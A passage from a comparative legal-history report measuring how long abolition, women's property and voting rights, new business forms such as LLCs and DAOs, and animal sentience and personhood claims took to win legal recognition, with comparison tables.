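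In the United States, reform of wives' property rights began piecemeal. Connecticut let wives write wills in 1809, and Maine let a wife control her property from 1821 if her husband became insane, a convict or a habitual drunkard. The earliest easily dated demand for a general right came in New York in 1836, when the legislator Thomas Herttell introduced a bill on wives' property. Ernestine Rose, a Polish-born reformer, petitioned for the bill and collected five signatures.

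Mississippi passed the first broad married women's property act in 1839, three years after a petition with five signatures, but its legislators were probably not responding to that petition. According to *Married Women's Economic Rights Reform in State Legislatures and Courts, 1839–1920* (2018), these laws were often by-products of other aims, such as debt relief. Mississippi was recovering from the financial panic of 1837, and under the act a wife's property was safe from her husband's creditors. Much of that property was enslaved people. Teaching Legal History's text of *An Act for the Protection and Preservation of the Rights and Property* provides that a woman who owns slaves keeps them and their children when she marries, so the act gave one excluded group a firmer right to own members of another.

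Brakel names New York's 1848 law as the first. The disagreement is partly about whether a wife had to control her property as well as own it. Mississippi let a wife own slaves but left her husband to manage them. According to Forrest, the laws in force by 1848 in New York, Pennsylvania and Rhode Island gave wives both ownership and control. If control is essential, the gap from 1836 to 1848 is 12 years. Mississippi didn't extend the right to wives' earnings until 1871.

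Almost every state gave married women property rights before women there could vote, so men made the decisions. At California's constitutional convention, one delegate recommended separate property for wives to his fellow bachelors, arguing that there was no "greater inducement for women of fortune to come to California".

The date of settled recognition in the United States is uncertain. University of Wisconsin–Madison's *New York's Married Women's Property Act, 1848* reports that most states had married women's property laws by the later nineteenth century. Forrest says that it took fifty years after 1848 for every state to act, although Florida and Alabama still had more limited laws in 1920. *Passage of the Married Women's Property Acts and Earnings Acts* (Geddes and Tennyson, 2013) found that scholars had used different dates for the same states. More than half of the states had probably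 acted well before 1898, so the gap before settled recognition is at most about 62 years.

In England the first organised demand was a set of petitions that campaigners circulated in 1855. *Property of Married Women*, an 1858 article, reports that they presented one signed by 3,000 women to Parliament in March 1856, along with others carrying more than 26,000 signatures. Barbara Leigh Smith Bodichon, who drafted the petition, had published a plain-language summary of the laws on women in 1854. Isolated complaints about coverture are certainly older, so the English gaps are minimums.

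Parliament began with a partial reform that made a fuller one harder to get. In 1857 it let legally separated wives keep their earnings. The University of Birmingham's *Bessie Rayner Parkes and The Married Women's Property Act* describes how conservatives then argued that the wives who needed help now had it. All wives gained ownership of their wages in 1870. In 1882, 27 years after the first petitions, they gained the right to hold and dispose of every kind of property as if they were single. Some legal differences from men remained until legislation in 1926, according to UK Parliament.

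According to Brakel, Dutch wives gained the right to own property in 1956, 117 years after the Mississippi Act.

### The women's vote

The wait for women's suffrage has two plausible start dates. In 1790 the French philosopher Condorcet published an essay arguing that women should have the full rights of citizens, including the vote. The first organised demand came in July 1848 from a convention at Seneca Falls, New York. The resolution on the vote was the only one the delegates did not pass unanimously, because some feared it would make the whole cause look ridiculous.

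The Wyoming Territory gave women the vote in 1869, 21 years after the Seneca Falls convention and 79 years after Condorcet argued for it, and kept the law when it became a state in 1890. Women had voted earlier in New Jersey, where the constitution of 1776 opened elections to "all inhabitants" with enough property. Some widows and single women used this right until 1807, when the legislature restricted voting to white men. Nobody is known to have campaigned for the right beforehand, so there would be no wait to measure even if it had lasted.

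Progress after Wyoming was slow and sometimes went backwards. In *Minor v. Happersett* (1875) the Supreme Court agreed that women were citizens but held that citizenship did not include the vote. Being recognised as a "citizen" or "person" therefore does not necessarily bring all other rights with it. Congress took the vote away from women in Utah in 1887, 17 years after the territory granted it, and they regained it only with statehood in 1896. Supporters first put a suffrage amendment before Congress in 1878, and the states ratified it in 1920, 72 years after Seneca Falls. Many southern states kept using other rules to stop black women from voting until the Voting Rights Act of 1965.

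New Zealand took much less time, 24 years. Mary Müller published *An Appeal to the Men of New Zealand* in 1869, under a pseudonym because her husband disapproved. Several suffrage bills failed over the following years. In 1893 campaigners submitted petitions with nearly 32,000 signatures, and the upper house passed a bill by 20 votes to 18, a margin so narrow that one member switching sides would have prolonged the wait. New Zealand became the first self-governing country to give women the vote in national elections.

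In Britain, the philosopher John Stuart Mill, then an MP, presented the first mass petition for women's suffrage on 7 June 1866, with about 1,500 signatures (Rix, 2025, *‘The first humble beginnings of an agitation’*). Mary Smith, from Yorkshire, had sent Parliament her own petition in 1832. Parliament gave the vote to most women over 30 in 1918 and to women on the same terms as men in 1928. Equal voting rights therefore came 62 years after the mass petition and 96 years after Smith's.

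Swiss women could not vote in national elections until 1971. That was 103 years after women in Zurich asked for the vote during a revision of the canton's constitution, and 62 years after campaigners formed a national suffrage association. A change to the Swiss constitution requires a referendum, and only men could vote in it. Two-thirds of voters rejected women's suffrage in 1959, and about two-thirds approved it in 1971. Swiss women had to persuade a majority of the men who turned out and a majority of the cantons, while women in most other countries had to persuade a majority of legislators. The canton of Appenzell Innerrhoden kept women out of its own elections until a federal court overruled it in 1990.

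### Women as "persons" in Canada

The 1929 ruling often said to have made Canadian women legal persons decided only whether they could be appointed to the Senate. Canada's constitution allowed the governor general to appoint "qualified Persons", and successive governments had maintained that this meant men. By 1929, women could already own property and sue, most could vote in federal elections, and one had sat in the House of Commons since 1921.

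In 1916 Emily Murphy became a magistrate in Alberta, and a lawyer in her courtroom objected that a woman could not hold the office because she was not a person in law. An Alberta court rejected a similar argument in 1917, and soon afterwards women's organisations began campaigning for Murphy's appointment to the Senate. In 1927 she and four other women petitioned the government to ask the Supreme Court of Canada whether women could be appointed to the Senate.

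The five women lost in April 1928. The judges accepted that "persons" would normally include women, but held that the drafters of the 1867 constitution could not have meant women to hold public office. The women appealed to the Judicial Committee of the Privy Council in London, then Canada's highest court of appeal. The Committee reversed the decision in October 1929 and called the exclusion of women from public office "a relic of days more barbarous than ours". The first woman senator took her seat in 1930.

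The gap is 12 years counted from 1917, or two counted from the petition of 1927. It is the shortest settled gap in this group, but it measures how long it took to open one office to people who already had most other rights. Despite the case's name, it is therefore a poor guide to how long recognition as a "person" usually takes.

### Same-sex marriage as a comparison

Legalising same-sex marriage changed the legal status of gay and lesbian relationships. It created no new rights-holder, since gay men and lesbians were already legal persons, but the case is still useful because its dates are recent and exact.

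Jack Baker and Michael McConnell applied for a marriage licence in Minneapolis in 1970 and sued when the clerk refused. Minnesota's supreme court ruled against them in *Baker v. Nelson* in 1971, and the US Supreme Court dismissed their appeal in 1972 in one sentence, saying it raised no substantial federal question. In 2001, 31 years after their application, the Netherlands became the first country to allow same-sex couples to marry. The US Supreme Court overruled *Baker* and extended marriage to same-sex couples nationwide in 2015, 45 years after Baker and McConnell had applied.

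### The gaps side by side

All of these campaigns succeeded, as famous campaigns tend to. The Equal Rights Amendment, which would write equality of the sexes into the US constitution, may be an example of one that is still waiting. Its supporters drafted it in 1923, and Forrest records that too few states approved it before earlier ratifications expired. By December 2026 the wait had lasted 103 years. The example is imperfect because women gained much of what the amendment promised through ordinary laws such as the Civil Rights Act of 1964, but leaving it out would make the record look more clear-cut than it is.

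Where a case has two or more defensible start dates, the table lists the gaps in the same order as the dates. The table includes same-sex marriage only for comparison, and it should not be counted in any pooled figure.

| Status sought | Start date | Recognition | First or settled | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom from slavery | 1688 | Vermont, 1777 | First | 89 |
| Freedom from slavery | 1688, 1787 or 1823 | British colonies, 1833 | Settled | 145, 46 or 10 |
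| Freedom from slavery | 1688 | United States, 1865 | Settled | 177 |
| Married women's property | 1836 | Mississippi, 1839 | First | 3 |
| Married women's property | 1836 | Most US states, by about 1898 | Settled | At most 62 |
| Married women's property | 1855 | England, 1882 | Settled | 27 |
| Women's vote | 1790 or 1848 | Wyoming Territory, 1869 | First | 79 or 21 |
| Women's vote | 1869 | New Zealand, 1893 | Settled | 24 |
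| Women's vote | 1848 | United States, 1920 | Settled | 72 |
| Women's vote | 1832 or 1866 | Britain, 1928 | Settled | 96 or 62 |
| Women's vote | 1868 or 1909 | Switzerland, 1971 | Settled | 103 or 62 |
| Women as "qualified persons" for the Senate | 1917 or 1927 | Canada, 1929 | First and settled | 12 or 2 |
| Constitutional equality of the sexes | 1923 | United States, none by December 2026 | Still waiting | More than 103 |
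| Same-sex marriage (comparison only) | 1970 | Netherlands, 2001 | First | 31 |
| Same-sex marriage (comparison only) | 1970 | United States, 2015 | Settled | 45 |

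## How long did companies and other organisations wait?

Companies could own property, sign contracts and go to court centuries before English wives could. Their wait for these powers is hard to measure because nobody campaigned for companies as people did for the vote. More recent waits are easier to measure, because American states have created several new kinds of organisation since 1975 and legislative records give the exact dates of most of the steps.

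### A history with no start date

In medieval Europe, monasteries, towns and guilds held property for longer than any of their members lived, and lawyers needed a way to say who owned it. Church lawyers came up with the *persona ficta*, or fictional person, an idea historians usually credit to Pope Innocent IV in the 1240s. Alexander and colleagues trace *ficta* to the Latin verb *fingere* and take it to mean "made", not "unreal" as modern readers might assume. Chesterman describes the purpose as practical from the beginning, since the device let an organisation survive its members and limited their risk.

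For a long time, founders who wanted their organisation to become a legal person usually had to petition a ruler or legislature for a charter. The Dutch parliament chartered the Dutch East India Company in 1602, giving it a monopoly on Dutch trade east of the Cape of Good Hope and the power to make treaties and wage war.

General incorporation laws let founders form a company by filing a registration form instead of a petition. New York passed one in 1811, but it covered only certain manufacturers and limited each company to $100,000 in capital and 20 years of existence. *The Origins Behind the Limited Liability Company* (Hamill, 1998) dates the invention of such laws to the late 1830s and 1840s, presumably because the earlier ones were so narrow. Britain let companies incorporate by registration in 1844. In 1855 it added limited liability, which means shareholders can lose what they invested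 but do not owe the company's debts.

The House of Lords settled how far this separation went in *Salomon v Salomon* (1897). Aron Salomon, a London bootmaker, had sold his business to a company in which he held 20,001 of the 20,007 shares and his family held the other six. When the company failed, its liquidator tried to make him pay its debts. The Lords ruled that he did not have to, because the company was a different person from him even though he controlled it.

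These dates can give almost any gap, depending on which two are chosen. The gap is 295 years from 1602 to 1897 and 11 years from 1844 to 1855, but neither figure measures how long a campaign took. People who petitioned for a charter wanted legal status for their own organisation, not for companies in general. The later reforms each added a different power, and guilds held property before lawyers had a theory to explain it. Without a first demand for one specific status there is no start date, so this history can't be included in any pooled estimate. Nor did the law develop steadily towards the modern company. *The Limited Liability Corporation*, a summary of research on British law from the sixteenth century to the 1850s, describes the idea that capitalism made limited liability necessary as hindsight.

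### Constitutional rights, one lawsuit at a time

American companies acquired constitutional rights gradually, mostly by going to court. In *Bank of the United States v. Deveaux* (1809), the national bank wanted to sue a Georgia tax collector in a federal court. Under the constitution, those courts can hear disputes between citizens of different states. The Supreme Court held that a company is not a citizen, but let the bank sue because the people behind it were citizens of another state.

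In 1816 New Hampshire tried to take control of Dartmouth College by rewriting its charter. In *Dartmouth College v. Woodward* (1819) the US Supreme Court ruled that the charter was a contract, and that the Constitution stopped the state from breaking it. The court protected the college even though it described a corporation as "an artificial being, invisible, intangible, and existing only in contemplation of law". States responded by reserving the right to amend any new charters they granted.

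In the most famous step, companies gained the protection of the Fourteenth Amendment through a case that did not formally decide whether they had it. The amendment, which the states ratified in 1868 to protect formerly enslaved people, guarantees every "person" the equal protection of the laws. In *Santa Clara County v. Southern Pacific Railroad* (1886), a railroad company argued that this included companies. The court decided the case on a narrow point about taxing fences. But the court reporter added a headnote, a summary printed above the judgment, which said the chief justice had remarked before the hearing that all the judges thought the amendment applied to companies. The chief justice had left it to the reporter whether to mention this. Later courts cited the case as if it had settled the question.

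Companies won protection from unreasonable searches in 1906, but the same judgment denied them protection from self-incrimination. In 1978 they won the right to spend money on referendum campaigns. *Citizens United v. Federal Election Commission* (2010) let them spend without limit on elections for public office, as long as they act independently of the candidates. They still cannot vote, and since 1869 the court has refused to count them as citizens under the clause that protects citizens of one state from discrimination in another.

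The 201 years between *Deveaux* and *Citizens United* are not a gap in the sense used for slavery or suffrage, because each right has its own start date. Equal protection took at most 18 years, since the amendment that promised it dates from 1868. This history, too, is unsuitable for pooling, but it suggests why companies did well. Dred Scott lost partly because the Supreme Court held that he could not sue. Companies could already sue and hire lawyers, so they could ask for the next right without waiting for anyone to take up their cause.

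Judges did all this without agreeing on what a company is. Chesterman describes three theories, which treat a company as a group of people using a single name, as a creation of the state, or as something with an independent reality. *Deveaux* fits the first theory and *Dartmouth College* the second. Chesterman quotes the philosopher John Dewey, who observed a century ago that courts and legislators do their work "sometimes without any conception or theory at all". An unresolved philosophical question therefore need not delay legal recognition, at least when the claim is practical.

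### The limited liability company

The American limited liability company, or LLC, began with Hamilton Brothers Oil Company, of Denver, which wanted the investors in its risky drilling ventures to be taxed like partners but protected from debts like shareholders. Corporations paid tax on their profits, and their shareholders paid again on the dividends. Partners paid only once and could set a venture's losses against their other income, but an ordinary partnership left them personally liable for its debts. Since the late 1960s the firm had been getting both advantages from the *limitada*, a Panamanian form of company. But a limitada could not raise more than $500,000, and the firm's advisers were unsure whether American courts would uphold its protection of investors from debts.

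One of those advisers, Frank Burke, drafted an American equivalent, and a senator introduced it in Alaska on 8 April 1975. Supporters said that investors outside Alaska would use the new form and bring in revenue at no risk to the state, according to papers in a committee file of the Alaska Legislature. Senators discussing the bill in 1976 compared the possible fees with what Delaware earned from registering corporations. The Senate passed it 14 to 4, but it died in a House committee, apparently for unrelated political reasons. The advisers took an identical bill to Wyoming, which enacted it on 4 March 1977 with little sign of opposition.

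That was less than two years after the first Alaska bill. It was the first recognition in the United States, but Germany had created a similar type of company in 1892, and Panama and Brazil also had one before anyone asked Alaska for the status.

The new law was of little use until the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) agreed to tax LLCs as partnerships. Its rules listed four features of a corporation: limited liability, central management, owners who can freely sell their shares, and an existence that does not depend on particular members. An organisation that lacked any two of these counted as a partnership. Burke had designed the LLC to lack the last two. A member needed all the other members' consent to transfer a full stake, and a member's death or bankruptcy would dissolve the business unless all the others agreed to continue.

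The IRS nevertheless took more than three years to confirm that Hamilton Brothers' LLC qualified. At almost the same time, in 1980, it proposed rules that would have taxed all LLCs as corporations. It received more than 60 critical responses, most of them on behalf of equipment lessors and businesses with foreign ventures, which the rules would also have hurt. The agency dropped the proposal in early 1983 and then studied the question for over five years. Florida passed an LLC law in 1982, but no other state did so that decade. Fewer than 100 businesses had become LLCs by 1988, according to Hamill's *The Story of LLCs*.

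On 2 September 1988 the IRS published a ruling that treated Wyoming's LLCs as partnerships. Two states passed LLC laws in 1990, four in 1991, ten in 1992 and eighteen in 1993, bringing the total to 36. That makes 1993 the year of settled recognition, 18 years after the first Alaska bill but only five after the tax ruling. Alaska passed its own law in 1994, and every state had one by the end of 1996. About 17,000 LLCs filed federal tax returns for 1993 and 809,000 for 2001. *Some Musings as LLCs Approach the Fifty-Year Milestone* (Hamill, 2021) reports that the number was almost 2.7 million by 2017.

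Hamilton Brothers never benefited. By 1988 the boom in independent oil exploration was over, and a 1986 tax reform had stopped most investors from using a venture's losses to cut their tax bills. But the same reform raised the tax burden on corporate profits, which gave ordinary profitable businesses a reason to want LLCs. Their lawyers took over the campaign. Ten volunteers held a conference call every Saturday morning for two years to draft a model law. Hamill, who dealt with them as an IRS lawyer, compares their commitment to that of a movement for social change, though unlike most such movements they had no organised opponents.

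### The benefit corporation

A benefit corporation is a for-profit company that the law requires to pursue some public benefit as well as profit. B Lab, a non-profit founded in 2006, certifies companies that meet its social and environmental standards, and it campaigned for a matching legal form because certification alone gave managers no legal protection if shareholders objected to their priorities. CNS Maryland's *Maryland Legalizes Socially Conscious Businesses* (2010) reports that B Lab had already certified more than 300 companies when Maryland became the first state to offer that protection.

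Maryland's lower house passed the bill by 135 votes to 5 (Maryland General Assembly, 2010). Innov8social's *6 States That Have Passed Benefit Corporation Legislation* (2011) lists five more states that had followed by October 2011, and more than half of the states had a similar law by about 2014. Maryland's law therefore came 4 years after B Lab was founded, and it took about 8 years for more than half of the states to have one. Both waits were shorter if B Lab did not ask for a new legal form at the outset. People had argued for decades that directors should consider more than shareholders' interests, but they were asking for a change to directors' duties, not for a new type of company.

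The spread has since stalled. The Grunin Center's *The State of Social Enterprise and the Law, 2025–2026* (2026) counts 42 states, plus the District of Columbia, with benefit corporation laws. In Mississippi, bills to create the form have failed nine years in a row. The Center cannot yet tell whether legislators have lost interest or whether most places that wanted the law already have it.

It is also unclear how many companies use the status. The researchers confirmed close to 7,000, but Delaware, probably one of the main centres, publishes no list. Colorado's register shows more than 3,000, but only about 1,000 were in good standing in April 2026. There is some evidence that the status is commercially useful. Chen and Mezzanotti (2026) found that Delaware's benefit corporations raise venture capital at twice the rate of traditional ones, partly because some investors prefer companies with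 a social purpose.

The low-profit LLC, which puts a charitable purpose ahead of making money, has been less successful than the ordinary LLC and the benefit corporation. Vermont created it in 2008, and 18 years later only eight states offer it. Rhode Island's legislators have considered repealing theirs in each of the last three years for which the Grunin Center reports. Studying only the two more successful forms would therefore overstate how reliably new business forms spread across the country.

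### Organisations run by software

A decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO, is a group that runs on rules written into software on a blockchain, a public record shared by many computers. Members vote with tokens, and the software carries out the result, for instance by paying money out of a common fund. People have formed DAOs to manage software, finance property and buy works of art, according to a memo from the Wyoming Legislative Service Office (2023). An early one, called The DAO, launched in 2016 and raised about $150 million. Within two months an attacker exploited a flaw in its code and drained roughly a third of the money.

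American law usually treats people who run a business together without registering it as a general partnership. A DAO's token-holders in the United States could therefore each be personally liable for all of its debts, as Kramer Levin's *The Rise and Recognition of the DAO* explains. In July 2018 Vermont became the first state to offer a remedy, a "blockchain-based" LLC. Wyoming followed in July 2021 with a law specifically for DAOs, Tennessee in April 2022 and Utah in 2023. The drafting was sometimes thin, and Tennessee's law, as quoted in Proskauer's *With New DAO Law on the Books, Utah Joins Race*, defines a decentralised organisation circularly, as a decentralised organisation organised under Tennessee's law.

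If the start date is 2016, the gap is two years to Vermont's law or five to Wyoming's. The real gap could be shorter, because launching an organisation is not a demand for its legal status, or longer, because people had been writing about such organisations since at least 2013.

Hardly any DAOs used the new laws. Kramer Levin counted nearly 5,000 active DAOs in 2022, with a combined $9.7 billion, but found fewer than five registered in Tennessee and none of the best-known ones registered in Wyoming. Members of SushiDAO, which governs a cryptocurrency exchange, chose the Cayman Islands and Panama. A lawyer quoted in Blockworks' *DAOs Favor Classic Tax Havens, Pass Up Crypto-friendly US States* complained that Wyoming had just added the idea of a DAO to its existing LLC law. The number of Cayman foundation companies, a form that DAOs often use, rose from 790 to more than 1,300 during 2024,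 according to Cayman Finance's *Cayman Islands emerges as global hub for Web3 foundations* (2025).

Wyoming tried again in 2024 with the decentralised unincorporated nonprofit association, which can own property and trade but cannot pay out profits to its members. The venture capital firm a16z crypto supported the law. According to Fortune (2024), the state's biggest challenge might be persuading existing DAOs to adopt the structure. Alabama's governor signed a similar law on 1 April 2026, and West Virginia has since added one to its code. The Block's *Alabama governor signs bill creating legal framework for DAO-like nonprofit entities* (2026) calls Alabama the second state to recognise DAOs, which is true only of this newer type of law. At least six states now have a DAO law of some kind. Settled recognition would take 26 states, so by that measure DAOs still lack it after ten years.

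### Why the first laws came quickly

The people who wanted these laws had money and professional help, and they didn't have to convince legislators that an LLC or a DAO deserved rights. An oil company's advisers wrote the LLC bill, B Lab had the support of hundreds of companies it had certified, and a16z crypto had invested in DAOs.

States also had a financial reason to approve new kinds of organisation. An American business can register in a state where it has no office, and Delaware earns large fees from companies that do. Kramer Levin describes Vermont, Wyoming and Tennessee as competing to become the "Delaware of DAOs". Hamill suspects that Florida passed its LLC law in 1982 to attract capital. Campaigners also have many chances to succeed, because they need only one state legislature to agree. In the early twentieth century, federal lawmakers discussed taking over the creation of companies,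 but the states' role was too well established. Hamill argues that the LLC would never have existed if the federal government had controlled company creation, and that starting in small states helped because legislators there were easy to approach.

Creating a new kind of company takes far less from existing rights-holders than abolition or women's suffrage did, and it may bring the state fees. But the IRS doesn't compete for registrations, and it stood to lose tax revenue from the LLC, so Wyoming's law had little practical effect for eleven years. Hamill thinks states also hesitated until the early 1990s because nobody knew whether courts elsewhere would respect an LLC's limited liability. If we count the LLC as recognised only once businesses could rely on it, its first gap is 13 years instead of two.

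Finally, these organisations all had humans behind them. Chesterman points out that a company's decisions can ultimately be traced to people, and that courts can "pierce the corporate veil" to make owners pay when they have used a company to commit fraud. Even the laws for software-run organisations still involve people. Alabama requires at least 100 members, and the West Virginia Legislature's *Decentralized Unincorporated Nonprofit Association Act* (2026) has the members authorise and direct any administrators. Lawmakers could assume that someone would answer for the organisation, but bills for AI-run companies put that assumption in doubt. The short gaps therefore show how quickly the law gives existing rights-holders a new way to organise, which is much easier than extending rights to an outsider.

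Like same-sex marriage, the benefit corporation and the low-profit LLC are in the table only for comparison, because they changed the terms of a status that already existed.

| Status sought | Start date | Recognition | First or settled | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited liability company | 1975 | Wyoming, 1977 | First in the United States | 2 |
| Limited liability company | 1975 | Most US states, 1993 | Settled | 18 |
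| DAO | 2016 | Vermont, 2018, or Wyoming, 2021 | First | 2 or 5 |
| DAO | 2016 | At least six US states by December 2026 | Still waiting for settled recognition | More than 10 |
| Benefit corporation (comparison only) | 2006 | Maryland, 2010 | First | At most 4 |
| Benefit corporation (comparison only) | 2006 | Most US states, about 2014 | Settled | About 8 |
| Low-profit LLC (comparison only) | 2008 at the latest | Eight US states by December 2026 | Still waiting for settled recognition | More than 18 |

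## How long have animals waited?

Animals have only sympathisers to campaign for them, whereas every new kind of company had people who wanted to use it. These sympathisers have sought protection from cruelty, legal recognition that animals can suffer, and legal personhood. Protection from cruelty took about three decades to win, and recognition of suffering took less than two. Campaigners for personhood have won a few cases, mostly in South America, but have lost every time in the United States.

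### Protection from cruelty

The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham compared the legal position of animals with that of slaves in a footnote to a book on law and morals, which he printed in 1780 and published in 1789. He looked forward to a day when animals might acquire rights, and thought the test should be whether a creature can suffer, not whether it can reason or talk. But he didn't ask Parliament for a law. John Lawrence, a writer on farming and horses, did in 1796, proposing that the state formally acknowledge the "rights of beasts" and punish wanton cruelty. Historians usually start with Bentham, but Lawrence better fits the rule that a demand must be for a specific status.

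Sir William Pulteney introduced the first bill in 1800. It would have banned bull-baiting, in which dogs attack a tethered bull, and the House of Commons rejected it by two votes. William Windham, a leading opponent, complained that reformers wanted to take away poor men's sports while rich men went on hunting. Another bill failed in 1802. In 1809 the House of Lords passed a broader one, but the Commons rejected it.

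In 1822 Richard Martin, an Irish MP, succeeded in passing an Act that made it an offence to beat or ill-treat horses, cattle and sheep. The Act came 33 years after Bentham's book and 26 years after Lawrence's proposal. Parliament did not protect dogs or ban baiting until 1835. Maine had outlawed the cruel beating of horses and cattle in 1821, so the wait for first recognition was a year shorter. The Massachusetts colony banned cruelty to domestic animals in 1641, but nobody is known to have campaigned for that ban, so there is no wait to measure.

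None of these laws took an animal away from its owner or stopped anyone from eating it. Most farmers gave up very little.

### Recognition that animals can suffer

Some laws go further and state that animals are sentient, meaning that they can feel things such as pain and pleasure. The British charity Compassion in World Farming petitioned the European Parliament for such a law in 1991, with more than a million signatures. Six years later, in 1997, European governments signed a treaty with a protocol that called animals "sentient beings". Another treaty moved those words into the European Union's main rules in 2009, 18 years after the petition. Governments must now pay "full regard" to animal welfare when they make policy in areas such as farming and transport, though they may make exceptions for religious rites and cultural traditions.

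Britain had to decide whether to keep this clause when it left the EU. In 2017 MPs voted by 313 to 295 against copying it into British law, and after a public outcry the government promised a law of its own. The bill ministers introduced in May 2021 covered only animals with backbones. They had also commissioned a scientific review of two groups without backbones: cephalopods, such as octopuses and squid, and decapods, such as crabs, lobsters and shrimps.

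The philosopher Jonathan Birch and colleagues at the London School of Economics published the results that November as *Review of the Evidence of Sentience in Cephalopod Molluscs and Decapod Crustaceans* (2021). They drew on more than 300 studies and used eight criteria for sentience. Three concern anatomy: whether the animal has pain receptors, whether it has brain regions that combine information from different sources, and whether the two are connected. A fourth is whether anaesthetics or painkillers change its response to injury. The other four concern behaviour: whether the animal weighs a threat against a reward, tends its wounds, learns to avoid harm, and seeks out painkillers when hurt.

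Birch and colleagues rated their confidence that a group of animals met each criterion, based on the amount and quality of the research. They called the evidence of sentience very strong if their confidence was high or very high on seven or more criteria, strong if on five or six, and substantial if on three or four. Octopuses met seven and true crabs five, while the evidence for lobsters and squid was substantial. A low score often meant only that few scientists had run the experiments, so Birch and colleagues recommended protecting all cephalopods and decapods, including species nobody had tested.

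Ministers amended the bill to include both groups, and it became law in April 2022, five months after the review came out. Campaigners had been asking for much longer, so the five months understate how long the change took. The Edinburgh charity Advocates for Animals published a report on the suffering of these animals in 2005, while Parliament was preparing a new animal welfare law. That law, passed in 2006, left them out, although it let ministers add them later if scientific evidence showed that they could suffer. Another campaign group, Crustacean Compassion, started in 2016. The wait was therefore 17 years counting from the 2005 report, or 6 years counting from 2016.

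The 2022 Act also imposed few obligations. It set up a committee that reports on whether ministers have considered how their policies affect animals. Ministers must reply to its reports but needn't change anything, and the Act did not stop restaurants from boiling lobsters alive.

### Personhood outside the United States

In 1993 the philosophers Paola Cavalieri and Peter Singer published *The Great Ape Project*, a book of essays with a declaration demanding life, liberty and freedom from torture for chimpanzees, gorillas and orangutans. These rights were to be enforceable at law, so 1993 is a reasonable date from which to measure the wait for animal personhood. Starting from Bentham's 1789 footnote would add 204 years, but he did not specify which rights he had in mind.

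The usual legal tool is habeas corpus, a procedure in which a judge orders a jailer to justify holding a prisoner. *Pittsburgh Zoo elephant case will head to Pennsylvania Superior Court*, an article by the animal advocacy group Species Unite, reports that Argentine courts recognised Sandra, an orangutan, as a legal person in 2015 and Cecilia, a chimpanzee, in 2016. Cecilia's case is the clearer win, because a judge in Mendoza granted habeas corpus and she moved to a Brazilian sanctuary the next year. Sandra's ruling came through a broader constitutional procedure, not habeas corpus as the article says, and she did not leave her zoo in Buenos Aires until 2019. Counting from 1993, the gap is 22 years to Sandra's ruling or 23 to Cecilia's.

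Ecuador's Constitutional Court went further in 2022 and ruled that wild animals in general have rights. The case concerned Estrellita, a woolly monkey whom officials had seized in 2019 from the woman who had kept her at home for 18 years. Estrellita died in a zoo within weeks, before her owner went to court. The court could rely on a constitution that already gave rights to nature, which helps explain why the case took only about three years.

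In July 2017 a Supreme Court judge in Colombia ordered that Chucho, an Andean bear, be moved from a zoo to a nature reserve, but another chamber of the same court reversed the order within weeks. In 2020 the Constitutional Court confirmed that habeas corpus does not cover animals. Species Unite also lists Chucho's case as a success, but under this report's rule a grant later taken back does not count, so animals in Colombia are still waiting.

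Results elsewhere have been mixed. The Islamabad High Court held in 2020 that animals have legal rights, and ordered the release of Kaavan, a zoo elephant. In India, a state high court declared all animals legal persons in 2018, but in 2023 the country's Supreme Court declined to give animals fundamental rights. Austria's Supreme Court refused in 2008 to let a chimpanzee have a guardian. In 2022, about three-quarters of voters in the Swiss canton of Basel-Stadt rejected a proposal to give non-human primates rights to life and bodily integrity.

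### Thirteen years of American lawsuits

The Nonhuman Rights Project, an American non-profit, filed its first habeas corpus petitions in New York in December 2013. The chimpanzees it represented included Tommy, who lived in a small cage on a used-trailer lot, and Kiko, who lived in a cage in a cement storefront. The group argued that holding the chimpanzees at all was unlawful, and every court rejected that argument. As Fahey (2026) recalls in *Brief of Amicus Curiae the Honorable Eugene M. Fahey*, the group did not accuse the owners of cruelty or ask for better cages.

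The Nonhuman Rights Project's best result was a loss in New York's highest court in 2022. Its client was Happy, an Asian elephant who had lived at the Bronx Zoo for 45 years. The court ruled against her by five votes to two, Dhanis and Nerozzi (2022) reported for Fox News. Fahey had voted to hear her appeal while he was a judge on the court, but he reached the compulsory retirement age before the argument. If he had stayed and sided with Happy, she would still have lost by four to three.

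Later American judges have been less divided. In *Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v. Cheyenne Mountain Zoological Society* (2025), all six participating justices of the Colorado Supreme Court ruled against five elephants. Seven chimpanzees lost in the Michigan Court of Appeals that October. Duane Morris' *Nonhuman Rights Project Loses Another "Personhood" Case* notes that the courts did not require the zoo to respond. In July 2026, the Michigan Supreme Court declined to hear an appeal in *Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v DeYoung Family Zoo, LLC* (2026), and only Justice Elizabeth Welch wrote a dissent.

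An early procedural step can look like a victory, as happened in Pennsylvania. On 13 January 2026 the Nonhuman Rights Project announced the state's first habeas corpus order for an animal, on behalf of elephants at the Pittsburgh Zoo. Species Unite's *History made for elephants held at the Pittsburgh Zoo* called it only the third such order in American history. But the judge had only set a date to hear the zoo's motion to dismiss, and told the zoo to justify the elephants' confinement if that motion failed, as Holt (2026) explains in *Judge Issues Pennsylvania’s First Habeas Corpus Order for Nonhuman Animals*. The motion succeeded in February. An appeal court upheld the dismissal in October, ruling that "Chattels have no right to the Great Writ" in a four-page order by Kunselman (2026), *Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v. Zoological Society of Pittsburgh*.

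Similarly, in April 2015 a New York judge issued an order for two research chimpanzees at Stony Brook University and amended it within hours. The Optimist Daily (2015) reported that the original order had effectively made them legal "people". Manifold's prediction market about AI settles on the first favourable ruling, so it could pay out on a headline like that.

One American case is still open. It concerns Mari and Vaigai, two elephants who share a 1.5-acre enclosure at the Honolulu Zoo. They lost in Hawaii's intermediate appeal court in January 2026, but the Hawaiʻi Supreme Court agreed to hear their case (*Order Accepting Application for Writ of Certiorari*, 2026). The justices heard it on 9 November (Angarone, 2026, *Hawaiʻi Supreme Court Weighs Who Should Be Freed From Captivity*) and had not ruled by early December. A win would entitle the elephants only to a hearing on whether they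 should go free.

### Do rights require duties?

Tommy, a chimpanzee, lost his case in New York in 2014 because he could not bear duties, a test that babies would also fail. Judge Rowan Wilson, one of two dissenters in the case of Happy the elephant, objected that this argument confuses those who can grant rights with those who can hold them. He argued that humans often grant rights to animals, even though elephants cannot grant rights to humans. For example, federal law forbids people to kill bald eagles, and Wilson reasons that this duty gives the eagles a corresponding right. If Wilson is right, the British Act of 1822 already gave rights to cattle. The Oregon judges who dismissed the neglected horse's lawsuit disagreed, holding that their state's cruelty law imposed duties on people without giving rights to animals.

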